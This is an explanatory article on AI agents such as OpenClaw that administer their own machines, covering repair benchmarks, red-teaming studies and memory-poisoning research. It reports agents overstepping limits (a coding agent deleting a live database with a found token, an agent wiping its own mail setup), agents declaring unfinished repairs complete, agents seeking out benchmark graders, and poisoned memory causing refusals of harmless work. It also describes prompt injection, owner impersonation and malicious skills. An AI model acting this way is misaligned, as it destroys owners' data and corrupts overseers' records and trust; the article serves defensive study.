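# AI agents that administer the machines they run on

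## What it means for an agent to run its own machine

An AI agent is a language model that plans and acts over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line or a file editor. Many agents now run as long-lived services, in which a program starts with the computer, keeps running, and calls the model whenever a message arrives or a timer goes off. The owner, meaning the person or organisation that set up the agent and has authority over the computer, often lets the agent install software, edit settings and restart programs. An agent with those permissions does the job of a system administrator, and it can change the programs and files that make up the agent itself.

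### The parts, and where they sit

A language model takes in text and puts out text. Its weights, a very large file of numbers, store what it learned in training. Its output affects a computer only when another program acts on it. That program is the harness, software that builds the model's prompts, runs the tool calls in its output and stores the results. The harness runs on a host, which may be a laptop, a rented server or a virtual machine. A service manager, part of the host's operating system, starts the harness when the host boots and restarts it if it crashes. The model usually runs elsewhere, on the computers of the company that supplies it, called the provider.

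The harness also reads and writes persistent state, the files that outlast one session and shape later ones: instructions, memory, and skills, which are packaged directions for particular tasks. Credentials are the keys and passwords that let the harness reach the model, an email account, or a cloud service. Control settings determine what the agent may do, who may command it, and what the harness records in its logs. The agent's hosting environment is the host and everything on it that the agent depends on.

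OpenClaw is an open-source agent that combines these parts. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot, a weekend project that let a language model run commands on a Mac in response to WhatsApp messages. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had more than three million monthly users by late April 2026. Its harness is a single long-running process called the Gateway. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes one Gateway per host, restarted by a service manager (launchd on macOS, systemd on Linux). According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, the Gateway holds the settings, the credentials and the connections to messaging apps.

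### One request, from message to changed file

An owner might write from a phone that last night's backup failed, and ask the agent to find out why and stop it from happening again. The message reaches the Gateway through WhatsApp, and the Gateway first checks the sender. By default, according to OpenClaw's *Security*, most chat channels send a stranger a pairing code and do not process the message. The Gateway then queues the owner's message. Runs within a session go one at a time, according to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, so they cannot interfere with each other's tools or history.

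Next the Gateway assembles the prompt from OpenClaw's base text, the available skills and several plain text files in the workspace, the folder in which the agent works. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, SOUL.md holds the persona and its boundaries, and MEMORY.md holds facts and decisions that the agent has kept from earlier sessions. The Gateway sends the prompt and the owner's message to the model, typically over the internet to a provider such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, though OpenClaw also supports models on the owner's own hardware. By default, the Gateway abandons a request if a cloud model sends nothing for 120 seconds, or a self-hosted model for 300 seconds.

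The model's output contains a tool call. The core tools in OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* read, edit and write files and execute shell commands, and this call runs a command that reports free disk space. On a default installation, the Gateway runs the command directly on the host without asking for approval, because the developers designed OpenClaw as a personal assistant for one trusted operator. The result, which shows that the disk is full, goes back to the model as text. The model then issues a command to delete old archives, and the cycle repeats until the agent has a reply for the owner. By default, a run can last up to 48 hours.

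Before it replies, the agent makes one more edit, adding an instruction to AGENTS.md to delete the oldest archives whenever the disk is 90% full. The Gateway saves the transcript to a database on the host and sends the reply. In the next session, the prompt includes that instruction along with whatever the owner wrote in the same file, and nothing marks who wrote what.

Only the model's computation took place off the host, and it left the weights unchanged. The prompt, the command, the new instruction and the transcript all passed through files and processes on the owner's machine, and the agent can reach most of them. OpenClaw keeps settings, credentials and transcripts in a folder separate from the workspace, but the workspace is only the default starting point for commands. A command that gives a full path can reach the rest of the host unless the owner has turned on sandboxing, which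 runs tool calls in a closed-off environment and is off by default.

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* counts anyone who can modify the Gateway's state or configuration as a trusted operator. It also advises whoever designs an installation to assume that others can manipulate the model. An unsandboxed agent with a shell meets the definition of a trusted operator, so a default installation gives an operator's power to the one component that OpenClaw's developers advise owners not to trust.

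A run can also start without a message. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, reports a two-week attempt by twenty researchers to break OpenClaw agents and describes how this worked in February 2026. By default, the Gateway prompted each agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist file, which OpenClaw calls a heartbeat. If nothing needed attention, the agent returned a fixed phrase that the Gateway did not pass on to the owner. Scheduled jobs, such as a briefing at seven each morning, ran separately, starting at set times without a new request from a person. According to OpenClaw's *Automation*, the two are now combined, and existing heartbeats become ordinary, editable scheduled jobs. OpenClaw's *How automations work* explains that the scheduler runs inside the Gateway. Jobs are stored in a database and survive a restart, but none starts while the Gateway is down.

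### Four powers

Write access is permission to change something, not just read it. On a host like this one, it can give its holder control over what the agent is told, what the agent may do, when it runs, and what the logs record.

The line about archives in AGENTS.md is a clear example of an agent changing its own future instructions. Shapira and colleagues point out that OpenClaw's agents can rewrite all of their instruction and memory files. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, similarly saves facts to its own memory, and each saved entry is in the system prompt from the next session onward, according to Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* The delay matters to anyone checking on such an agent, because the session in which it makes the edit can look normal and its behaviour changes only later.

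The control settings determine what the agent may do. Suppose the owner has barred the agent from using a download tool, and the agent, needing a missing library, removes the ban from the settings file. The Gateway applies changes to tool settings while it runs, without a restart, according to OpenClaw's *Config hot reload*. It checks that an edited file is valid, but this check does not cover who edited it. OpenClaw's own configuration tool has a guard that stops the agent from changing some settings, but GitLab's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026) documents gaps in it.

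An agent that administers its own machine can change when it runs. It can restart the Gateway, delete a job that would have run a check, or add one that wakes it at three each morning to test the backup. When an owner keeps asking for the same task, an OpenClaw agent is supposed to propose a schedule in plain words and create the job once the owner confirms. An agent with shell access can also use the operating system's own scheduler, which doesn't involve that confirmation.

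Audit collection in OpenClaw is a setting, so an agent short of disk space could switch it off. OpenClaw would then stop recording audit events, and it would not rebuild the missing entries when someone switched collection back on. Any process with access to the transcript files can read them, so OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* advises owners to treat disk access as the trust boundary. The permissions it recommends let the Gateway's user account write to the files as well as read them.

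A default installation grants all four powers together, though an owner could in principle grant one and withhold the rest. Tool calls run with the full privileges of the user account that runs the Gateway, as Li and colleagues note, and the instructions, settings, schedule and transcripts are all files that this account can write. Even if an owner separates the powers, control of the settings may give the agent the others, because the settings determine which tools it has and what the Gateway logs.

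### Why owners hand these powers over

In 2001, long before language models could write commands, IBM launched a programme in autonomic computing, its term for computers that manage themselves. The name comes from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and breathing without conscious effort. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), by the IBM researchers Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess, is the standard account of the programme. It argued that computer systems were becoming too complex for even skilled people to install, tune and maintain, and that administrators should set the goals while the systems configure, optimise, heal and protect themselves.

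Their design pairs a managed element, such as a database or a storage device, with an autonomic manager, a program that runs in a loop. The manager monitors the element, analyses the measurements for signs of trouble, plans a change and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge at each stage. In the backup repair, reading the disk report is monitoring, inferring that the backup ran out of room is analysis, and choosing which archives to delete is planning. The shell command then executes the plan. AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md serve as the store of knowledge.

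For two decades engineers built such loops mostly from fixed rules. Service managers restart a crashed program. Kubernetes, which Google released in 2014, compares the software running on a group of machines with a description of what should be running and corrects any difference. Such rules cover only the faults their programmers foresaw. AutoGPT, which appeared in March 2023, was the first program to make the wider public aware that a language model could run the loop. A model can write a new command for an unforeseen fault, which also means that nobody can list in advance the changes it might make.

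An agent that runs its own machine can repair it when a fault occurs at night or an update breaks something, which appeals to an owner with one small server who cannot pay someone to be on call. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page from the Northeastern University group behind several of the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, gives examples. After a restart wiped out libraries that the browser needed, the agents identified and installed the missing ones, then wrote a startup script to prevent a repeat. When the program that links them to their email crashed, they logged in again and updated their settings at three in the morning without being asked. The page's tone is enthusiastic, agents may have written parts of it, and it gives no count of repairs that failed. It also says the agents set up email without instructions, whereas *Agents of Chaos* describes a process that needed significant human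 assistance.

Some owners hand over more control than they need to because approving each action is tedious. Li and colleagues cite a Microsoft security assessment that found most users had set OpenClaw to automatically approve every action of a given type.

### When the administrator is a program on the machine

Kephart and Chess drew the manager and what it manages as separate boxes, though they expected the distinction between them to blur over time. In an agent such as OpenClaw, that distinction has largely disappeared.

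A human administrator who breaks a server's network settings can still walk over to the server. An agent that makes the same mistake may lose its connection to the model, and with it any means of noticing or undoing the mistake. OpenClaw prevents some of these failures by ignoring edits that make its settings file invalid and keeping the last good configuration. But if the agent replaces the provider's key with an expired one, a check of the file's format will not catch the error. The next model request will fail, and the agent will have no model output with which to restore the old key. Stopping the Gateway also stops the scheduler inside it, so a job that was due to check on the agent in an hour will not run. The service manager runs outside the Gateway and can restart it, but with the same files, including any faults in them.

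Supervision also changes, because the owner learns what an agent did from the transcript and logs, which sit on a disk the agent can write to. Human administrators with full privileges present the same problem, and organisations have long dealt with it by copying the logs to a machine the administrator does not control. The owner can also question a human administrator, whose memory is separate from the server. But an agent's memory is a file on that server. If a line is deleted from MEMORY.md along with the matching entries in the transcript, the agent's next account of events will omit what they recorded, even though the agent isn't lying. The agent cannot alter records that other parties hold, such as a provider's record of the requests it served.

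### Three causes of harm

An owner finds that the agent has turned off audit collection. This could have three quite different causes, and the owner can't tell which from the setting alone.

The agent may have turned off logging in the course of its job, to save space on a disk that was filling up, without anyone intending harm.

An outsider may have manipulated the agent through prompt injection, in which the agent reads an email or a web page that contains instructions and carries them out. OpenClaw's developers say that in most failures, "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." Li and colleagues describe a more lasting attack called memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets instructions into SOUL.md or MEMORY.md and the harness then loads them at every start. Attackers can also use skills. When the security firm Koi Security audited OpenClaw's public marketplace in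 early 2026, it found 341 malicious skills among 2,857.

Or the agent's behaviour may have been misaligned, meaning it pursued a goal that neither its owner nor an outsider gave it. It might have switched off the audit because the entries would show that it had reported a backup test it never ran.

Each cause needs a different remedy. Backups and a trial run before each change limit the damage from accidents. To guard against manipulation, an owner can restrict who may message the agent and what unvetted text reaches it, but neither restriction helps if the problem comes from the model's own training. A safeguard against misaligned behaviour has to hold even when the agent works against it, so it can't be one that the agent can edit. To tell the causes apart, an investigator needs evidence from before the change showing what the agent had read, who wrote it, and what reason the model's output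 gave. If nobody kept older copies of MEMORY.md, an agent following an instruction that an attacker planted there weeks earlier can be mistaken for a misaligned one.

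## How well agents do server work, and how it goes wrong

An owner who gives an agent control of a server trusts it to find faults, repair them and leave everything else alone. Researchers measure how well agents do this with benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with fixed grading rules. They install a working application on test machines, send it simulated traffic, break something, and give an agent a limited time to fix it. In the two newest benchmarks that set one task at a time, the best agents fully completed 64% and 78% of attempts, and many of their failures resemble accidents on real servers.

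### Repairing one fault at a time

AIOpsLab and ITBench, two benchmarks from 2025, mostly put a single fault into an otherwise healthy application, and agents now do fairly well on them. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reused 34 problems from the two benchmarks. Stratus, an agent built for this work and running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, repaired the fault in 83% of them.

The full set of 90 problems includes 13 with kinds of failure that the older benchmarks lacked. Stratus both diagnosed and repaired the fault in 64% of runs on the older problems, but in 18% of runs on these 13. In one of the 13, a disk returned occasional read errors. The agents blamed the application's handling of errors, and none suggested examining the disk.

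Agents also tended to settle on the first oddity they found. When Clark and colleagues added brief, harmless disturbances to the test systems, every agent's diagnoses got worse. Some agents found evidence of the real fault but set it aside because it did not fit the disturbance they were investigating. Still, 22% to 62% of runs with a wrong diagnosis, depending on the agent, ended with a working service, either because a standard remedy happened to fit the symptom or because the agent kept trying when the fault persisted.

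Newer models have since replaced the ones in that test, but diagnosis is still hard. The independent tester Artificial Analysis runs a version of ITBench that covers only diagnosis, and the top score is 56.2%, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tests repair more strictly. Its 20 tasks use an online shop, a business management system and a workplace chat service, and agents have an hour per task. After the agent finishes, the grader monitors the service under fresh traffic for three minutes. It also restarts the affected part or triggers the fault again, and checks that the agent has kept the data intact and changed nothing outside the task's permitted scope. The best configuration, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at a high reasoning setting, passed 64.3% of the time.

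Agents often found the right fix but still failed the task. They took their first correct step after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 runs, the agent carried out every step of the reference repair, yet only 59% of those runs passed. In about half of the others, the agent stopped before the service had recovered, for example while a queue of delayed work was still clearing. Nearly all the rest failed a safety check, often because the agent made a harmful change after the fix. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest added only 4.6 percentage points and more than doubled the cost.

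*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents powers closer to those of an agent on its own server. They worked as root, the account with full control of a machine, and could log in to neighbouring machines. The 12 tasks included restoring a machine's power, recovering a damaged database and setting up a storage cluster. Claude Fable 5, running in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, completed the task perfectly in 28 of 36 attempts.

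Gao and colleagues found that, across all 18 combinations of agent and model, agents passed 91.5% of checks on whether the service worked, 80.9% of checks on whether a repair would last (for instance, through a restart), and 38.9% of checks on whether they had cleaned up afterwards. The cleanup checks came from only two tasks, so the last figure is weak evidence about server work in general.

### Looking after a service continuously

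An agent that runs as a service has to notice faults as well as repair them, and a second fault may occur before it has dealt with the first. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this by introducing about 60 faults in an hour. A timer started the agent every two minutes, and each time the agent received the full history of alerts and its own notes. The agent earned a third of the credit for a fault by connecting it with the right alerts, another third by also finding the cause, and the last third by then repairing it.

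The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and none repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. A fixed set of rules with no language model came second, with 33.5. The best method also used fixed rules, to group alerts before passing them to the model. Four methods caused users 24% to 51% more disruption than taking no action when they used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, but reduced disruption when they used GPT-5.6 Luna.

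These scores come from inexpensive models tested under harsh conditions. About six faults were active at once, and each lasted only four to twelve minutes before the test removed it. One agent that fully handled none of the faults in the main runs handled 16.7% in shorter runs with five faults each. Those runs differed in other ways too, so Tian and colleagues could not attribute the improvement to the lighter load alone. An owner with one small server will rarely see six faults together, but the result is still a warning for larger operations, where one failure often causes others.

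None of these scores measures how often an agent would cut off its own connection to its model. The agents in Incident-Arena, for example, worked from a separate container, so they could break the shop or the chat service without losing that connection. An agent that maintains its own host could lose its connection by breaking the host.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

Benchmark agents also don't deal with outsiders, unlike the six OpenClaw agents that Shapira and colleagues studied. Over two weeks, twenty researchers, most of whom did not own an agent, tried to break them. Each agent had its own virtual machine in the cloud with a 20 GB disk, an email account and access to Discord, a chat service. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6. All six had unrestricted shell access, and some also had administrator rights.

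**The deleted mail setup**

A researcher who was not Ash's owner emailed it a made-up password and asked it to keep the password secret. Ash later revealed that a secret existed, though not what it was, and the researcher asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After looking for alternatives, it offered to reset the whole email account on its machine, which it called the "nuclear" option. The researcher approved, and did so again when Ash asked a second time.

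Ash then deleted its local mail setup and reported that the reset was complete. The email was still on the provider's server, where the owner could see it. Ash had lost its own access to mail, and the owner had to reinstall the setup by hand. Ash had asked for confirmation twice, but never from the owner.

Ash was also asked to write the time of each check into a file and watch whether the file went out of date. It started two background scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, but gave neither a way to stop. It then said the setup was complete. When asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop later. It still left the two scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

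In other attempts, the agents did stop. Ash watched its files for about three minutes, found that they had stopped changing, and finished. When researchers told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages, the agents did so for about an hour, then ended the scheduled jobs that kept the exchange going. Flux had also set up a job to check for new messages indefinitely.

**The overloaded mail server.** A researcher asked Doug and Mira to remember all their conversations. Each agent created a file and added every exchange to it, without telling the owner that the file would keep growing. The researcher then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB each. After the tenth, the mail server stopped working. Ten attachments total only about 100 MB, so a limit in the mail system is a likelier cause than a full 20 GB disk. The growing files did burden storage, but the study does not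 show that they caused the failure.

One researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of the agent Ash's owner. In a channel where the two had already talked, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID had not changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of its earlier suspicion and accepted the name as proof of ownership. On the researcher's orders, Ash deleted the files holding its memory, tool settings and character, changed its name and gave the researcher administrative access.

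The same trick worked again after the two weeks ended, when a researcher posing as the owner told Ash that a named person was planning violence. Ash sent the false accusation to everyone on its mailing list. Another researcher controlled some of Ash's behaviour by editing an outside document that Ash had linked to in its memory.

Some agents complied with people who didn't claim to be their owner. Doug and Mira ran most of the shell commands that a stranger asked for. Ash gave another stranger a list of 124 emails when pressured about a deadline. Jarvis refused to give out a Social Security number when asked for it directly, then disclosed it when the same person asked for the whole email containing it.

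In another case, a researcher objected that Ash had named them in a public post, and rejected each remedy Ash offered as inadequate. Ash removed names from its memory, agreed to leave the server and stopped answering other people, but refused to delete its entire memory file. A message from its real owner immediately ended the episode.

### What the agents refused, and what the study can show

The refusals were often sound. One agent refused to follow instructions hidden in coded text and in an image, and it rejected more than a dozen attempts to switch off its restrictions using fake system settings. Ash would not forge the sender's address on an email. Jarvis would not alter stored emails directly, although it shared a disk with the mail server and a researcher argued at length that it was meant to use this access. Doug and Mira would not let a stranger browse their configuration files.

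Doug and Mira also rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and to have lost control of the owner's accounts. But their check was weak, because they asked the Discord account that the email described as stolen and took its answer as proof.

The agents showed some skill as administrators too. Doug taught Mira to download research papers, and together they worked out that Mira's machine had no browser and that the website was blocking that machine. None of the agents could fix an unknown error that kept cutting off Quinn's replies on politically sensitive subjects, which came from the model provider's service, not the host.

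Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, which takes only one example. They did not count how often the agents handled similar requests well or record every failed attack, so the study gives no failure rate. Both models are now old. The researchers also went against OpenClaw's security advice by letting people who did not own the agents talk to them. Following that advice would have kept the false owner and the person with the secret away from Ash, but it would not have prevented the endless scripts, because an owner could easily make the same request.

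### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an agent did far more damage without anyone trying to trick it. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test version of the system when it hit a credentials problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. The volume held the live database, and Railway stored the volume's backups with it, so a single request deleted both.

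Ash's deletions mostly disabled Ash itself. The PocketOS agent kept working normally, but rental firms could not see who was due to collect a car.

Reports differ on whether PocketOS got its data back, because they describe different moments. The founder, Jer Crane, first said that the newest backup the company could restore was three months old, and staff began rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails. Railway, which hosted the data, later recovered it from disaster backups that customers could not access.

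The deletion fits a wider pattern. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues publicly reported incidents, including 72 that caused harm outside research settings. Of these, 23 came from an action on the wrong target and 21 from unchecked authority. Most of the harm involved no attacker. The catalogue probably overrepresents incidents that people like to write about, so these shares may not hold for unreported failures.

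### Four recurring faults

Many of these failures began with a wrong idea of what depended on what. Ash treated the mail setup on its machine as the mailbox itself, and overlooked that its owner needed that setup too. Inspecting a system can also change it. In one of Gao and colleagues' database tasks, the most recent changes were in a separate log file, and opening the database before copying that file could make the database software discard the data the agent was meant to recover. Agents in 13 of the 18 combinations made this kind of mistake at least once.

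The endless scripts had no condition for stopping, and the same fault appeared in routine work. One agent in the study by Shapira and colleagues, told to check email and respond when appropriate, kept replying to messages it had already answered until people limited it to unread mail. Repair agents also had trouble stopping. In runs where Fu and colleagues could track a complete fix, agents that changed nothing after the fix passed 70% of the time, against 53% for those that kept making changes. To stop at the right time, an agent needs a way to check whether the work is done, and the request often doesn't supply one.

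Agents also reported success when they had not succeeded. On tasks with several faults, Fu and colleagues recorded 595 runs in which the agent carried out only part of the repair. The agent declared 549 of them complete, but only 15 of the 595 passed. Such a report may be an honest mistake, because a command can finish without an error and still fail to do what the user wanted, as Ash's reset did. One InfraBench task came from a real incident in which a rebuilt server no longer matched its entry in a shared registry. Some agents saw the status "approved" and stopped without checking the security keys behind it. Owners can guard against such errors by testing the result itself, for example by opening the mailbox or restoring a file from the backup.

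The most damaging fault was taking an irreversible step without an adequate check. The PocketOS agent could have looked up what the volume contained and where its backups were before deleting it. Reviewers of the InfraBench logs found similar shortcuts, including one agent that wiped a database machine to make it rejoin its group. They flagged 27 of 16,511 commands, but their records do not show that all the others were safe. Even if such commands are rare, a single one can do serious damage, as it did at PocketOS.

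### Operator error and agent error

People made several of these failures possible. Ash's owner had given it no tool for deleting a single email, and strangers could give it orders. PocketOS had created a token to manage web addresses and left it where the agent could read it, and Railway did not limit what the token could do. A careless or dishonest employee with the same access could have done the same damage.

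The agents were still at fault. A competent administrator would have asked the owner before removing a mail system, and would have stopped two scripts after noticing that they would never end. Ash listed the problems with those scripts in its answer, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain its mistake.

Benchmarks help separate the two kinds of error because every agent gets the same access and instructions. In 448 failed runs, agents changed something the task did not allow, even with the narrow permissions that Fu and colleagues set. Fu and colleagues also cite DBA-Bench, a test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of problems and the best automated system 17.9%. An owner who replaces a skilled person with an agent may be adding risk, even if every permission is set correctly. But for an owner who could never afford an administrator, the alternative may be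 a server that nobody repairs.

Most of the agent errors here look like accidents, and the false owner succeeded through manipulation. The clearest sign of misaligned behaviour comes from the benchmarks. In InfraBench, 22 of the 27 flagged commands were attempts to find or use the grading system. One agent ran the grading script and read the files that held its score, and another downloaded the published solution. Nobody had asked for this, and it didn't help repair the broken service.

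Owners can address their part of the problem now by limiting what each access token can do. A token that worked only for web addresses would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, however badly the agent reasoned. A more careful model would have made the deletion less likely, but the actual token would still have allowed it.

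## Files that an agent reads back as its instructions

An agent can become less careful from one week to the next, even if its model stays the same, because it takes instructions from files that it can rewrite. A mistake that the agent saves in one of these files, or a false statement that an outsider gets it to save, can affect how it acts in later sessions.

### One line in a memory file

During a session, the agent writes a sentence to a memory, persona, rules or skill file, which the harness loads into a later prompt. The model treats the sentence as guidance because nothing distinguishes it from what the owner wrote. The sentence then influences the agent's next actions and the next notes it saves, so the process repeats.

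Suppose an agent backs up a small firm's server every night, then restores one file to check that the backup works. On 1 March the check passes, and the agent writes in MEMORY.md: "Backups are verified, skip the check." The line is harmless as a note about that night's archive, but on 2 March the agent reads it as a standing rule. It makes the backup, skips the check and records "backup complete, verified" in its notes. A week later it turns the routine into a skill and leaves out the check because its recent runs didn't include one. On 12 March a failing disk begins to damage the archives. By 22 March the agent has three weeks of notes about verified backups, which give it reason to say yes if the owner asks whether the backups are sound.

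Nobody attacked this agent. Deleting the original line on 22 March would not repair the damage, because the skill would still lack the check and the notes would still list the archives as reliable. But agents also improve through this loop. A line such as "stop the accounts database before copying it" reaches later sessions the same way and keeps the agent from repeating a mistake.

### Capability, identity and knowledge

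*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's persistent state into three kinds. Capability is what the agent can do, which OpenClaw stores in the skills folder. Identity is the agent's character, its rules and its profile of the owner, stored in SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md, AGENTS.md and USER.md. Knowledge is the facts, preferences and habits in MEMORY.md. The backup line started as knowledge and became part of a capability.

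Wang and colleagues then tested how much harm an attacker could cause by tampering with each kind of file. They ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini with access to Gmail, to the payment service Stripe in test mode, and to the computer's files. The 12 harmful outcomes included emailing a passport scan to a stranger, refunding all recent charges and deleting the agent's own workspace. In most tests, the researchers got false content into a file, then opened a new session and sent a request that would do harm if the agent relied on that content. For example, a false note about a refund habit could make a request for "the usual" refunds look routine. An attack counted as a success only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation. They tested each model on 88 cases and ran each case five times.

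| Kind of tampering | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| Knowledge | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% |
| Identity | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
| Capability | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% |

Opus 4.6 acted on a false fact in 40% of cases when the fact had come up earlier in the same conversation, and in 80% when it was in MEMORY.md. The gap was smaller for the other three models, and GPT-5.4 showed almost none. Newer models have since replaced all four.

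Depending on the model, agents also saved 75% to 100% of the false entries for MEMORY.md and 65% to 96% of those for the identity files. The researchers sent these entries over Telegram, as an owner would, so the rates do not measure how often an agent would save the same text from a web page.

In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) cover more of those routes. They compare OpenClaw-like agents with ordinary computer systems and note that an operating system can restrict who edits an important file and detect tampering, whereas these agents trust whatever their memory files contain at startup. Of their 60 tasks on persistent state, 20 begin with a document that the user asks the agent to process, and most of another 20 begin with a malicious skill. In the remaining 20, which have no attacker, the agent saves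 passwords to its memory along with findings from its ordinary work, and a later question can reveal the passwords.

On OpenClaw, these tasks ended in a security failure 76.7% of the time with GPT-5.4, 53.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.0% with Opus 4.6. The GPT-5.4 figure is close to its knowledge result in the table, but the Opus figure is far below its own. Opus may be less likely to follow instructions in a document than a direct request from its user, but this is only a guess because the tasks differ in many ways.

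Niu and colleagues also tested SeClaw, a version of OpenClaw with added defences. It cut GPT-5.4's failure rate to 30.0%, but Opus's rose to 31.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's to 61.7%. They attribute the Gemini increase to SeClaw's more rigid tool calls, which have required fields. Gemini filled these fields with real passwords it had masked in free text. An owner therefore can't assume that a defence that helps one model will help another.

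### Skills can run code that the model never reads

A line in MEMORY.md has an effect only if the model reads it and follows it. A skill has a text file of directions, SKILL.md, but may also include scripts. The agent can run a script by name without reading its code, so the model sees what the script prints but not necessarily what it does.

Wang and colleagues tested the two parts of a skill separately. Harmful directions in SKILL.md worked 75% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and 3.3% of the time on Opus 4.6. Harmful scripts worked every time on both. Opus hadn't read the scripts, so its much better judgement about text didn't protect it. GPT-5.4 sometimes opened a script and refused to run it, which lowered the scripts' success rate on that model to 77.1%.

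Some skills also include a plugin, which the Gateway loads into its own process. A malicious plugin can copy passwords before the model has received any text. In tests by Niu and colleagues, such plugins succeeded every time on OpenClaw and on NVIDIA's variant, NemoClaw, with all five models. They always failed on SeClaw, which doesn't load plugins that come with skills, so its users can't extend their agent that way.

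Owners should therefore treat a skill as software by checking who published it, reviewing its scripts and running them in a sandbox that limits what they can reach. Scripts that the agent wrote need the same care. The agent may have understood a script when it wrote it, but in a later session it may run the script based only on its name and description.

### How long a planted instruction lasts

OpenClaw loads MEMORY.md into the prompt, but many other memory systems store separate entries and retrieve only those that seem relevant to the current request. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested five such systems in *MemoryDojo*. They added a malicious instruction to one tool result, let the agent continue with ordinary tasks, and tracked what happened over runs of up to 60 sessions.

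With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, a simple version of the instruction changed the agent's behaviour in at least one later session in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system. After an automated process refined the wording for each system, the range was 30% to 71%.

The instruction also spread within the agent's memory. In 18% to 40% of the later sessions that retrieved it, at least part of it came from entries that the memory system had written or rewritten after the original attack. For the refined wording, the range was 37% to 63%. MemoryDojo does not copy retrieved memories into new records, so the agent's own later actions and replies were a main source of the new copies. Three weeks of "verified" in the backup notes would build up the same way. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries can make an instruction look like an established practice.

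The effect faded over time in four of the systems but held steady in Letta, which keeps a block of core memory in every prompt, much as OpenClaw does with MEMORY.md. More than 30 sessions after the attack, Letta's agent still followed the instruction in about 15% of tasks. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, the instruction had no later effect in Letta, but it still affected 45% of runs in another system, Memora.

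*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found that poisoned memory entries shifted 55% to 67% of their responses towards the attacker's aim. Entries from tools or other agents did more damage than entries from users, and an agent that administers a server takes in tool output all day.

Some poisoned entries stop an agent from working instead of making it do something harmful. In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted a false rule in an OpenClaw agent's memory, and the agent refused harmless requests in later sessions. An owner might mistake the refusals for excessive caution in the model.

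### Locking the files

The most direct defence is to stop the agent from changing these files. Wang and colleagues tried a mild form of this by adding an instruction to AGENTS.md that told the agent to show the owner any change that could affect later sessions and wait for approval. On average, agents then wrote 5% of the malicious changes, down from 87%. They also wrote only about 6% of the legitimate changes, such as a note of the firm's refund policy, down from 100%.

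Wang and colleagues conclude that models can't reliably tell the two apart, and that an agent safe from poisoning is also unable to learn. This is a little too pessimistic, because the instruction told the agent to hold back changes until the owner approved them, so the owner could still have accepted the useful ones. But owners would have to spend time reviewing the changes, and many already approve actions without looking at them.

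The model could also ignore the instruction, and Sonnet 4.5 still wrote 16.8% of the malicious changes. File permissions that the agent cannot alter would have stopped all of these changes and kept Ash from deleting its own memory for the false owner, but they would also have blocked every useful note. A compromise is to lock the rules and persona files, which seldom need to change, and leave MEMORY.md writable. That protects the owner's rules but still lets in false knowledge, which did at least as much harm as false identity in the tests above.

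Another approach leaves the files open and limits what the agent may do because of them. Wang and colleagues wrote a checklist for the agent to use before any action with serious consequences. One item has the agent check whether the action follows from a clear instruction by the owner or only from a stored note. On Sonnet 4.5, the checklist cut the success rate of knowledge attacks from 89.2% to 17.5%, and of identity attacks from 85.4% to 9.2%. Capability attacks still succeeded 63.8% of the time, because a script can do damage without the agent consulting the checklist.

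The checklist was a skill, and it helped much less when the researchers installed it without loading it at the start of each session. They did not measure how often it delayed ordinary work. It still seems a better tradeoff than a lock, because the agent can keep learning from its notes without treating them as permission.

### Filters and labels

A filter can screen each entry before the agent saves it. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested one on plain false statements, such as the wrong number of playlists in a user's music account. These made up 1.2% of the memory and cut the agent's accuracy on questions about past conversations from 85% to 30%. The filter caught 83% of hidden instructions in a separate test, but it let through all 360 false statements. Rejecting them would have required access to the right answers. Such a filter would also let an agent that administers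 a machine save "Backups are verified" when they are not.

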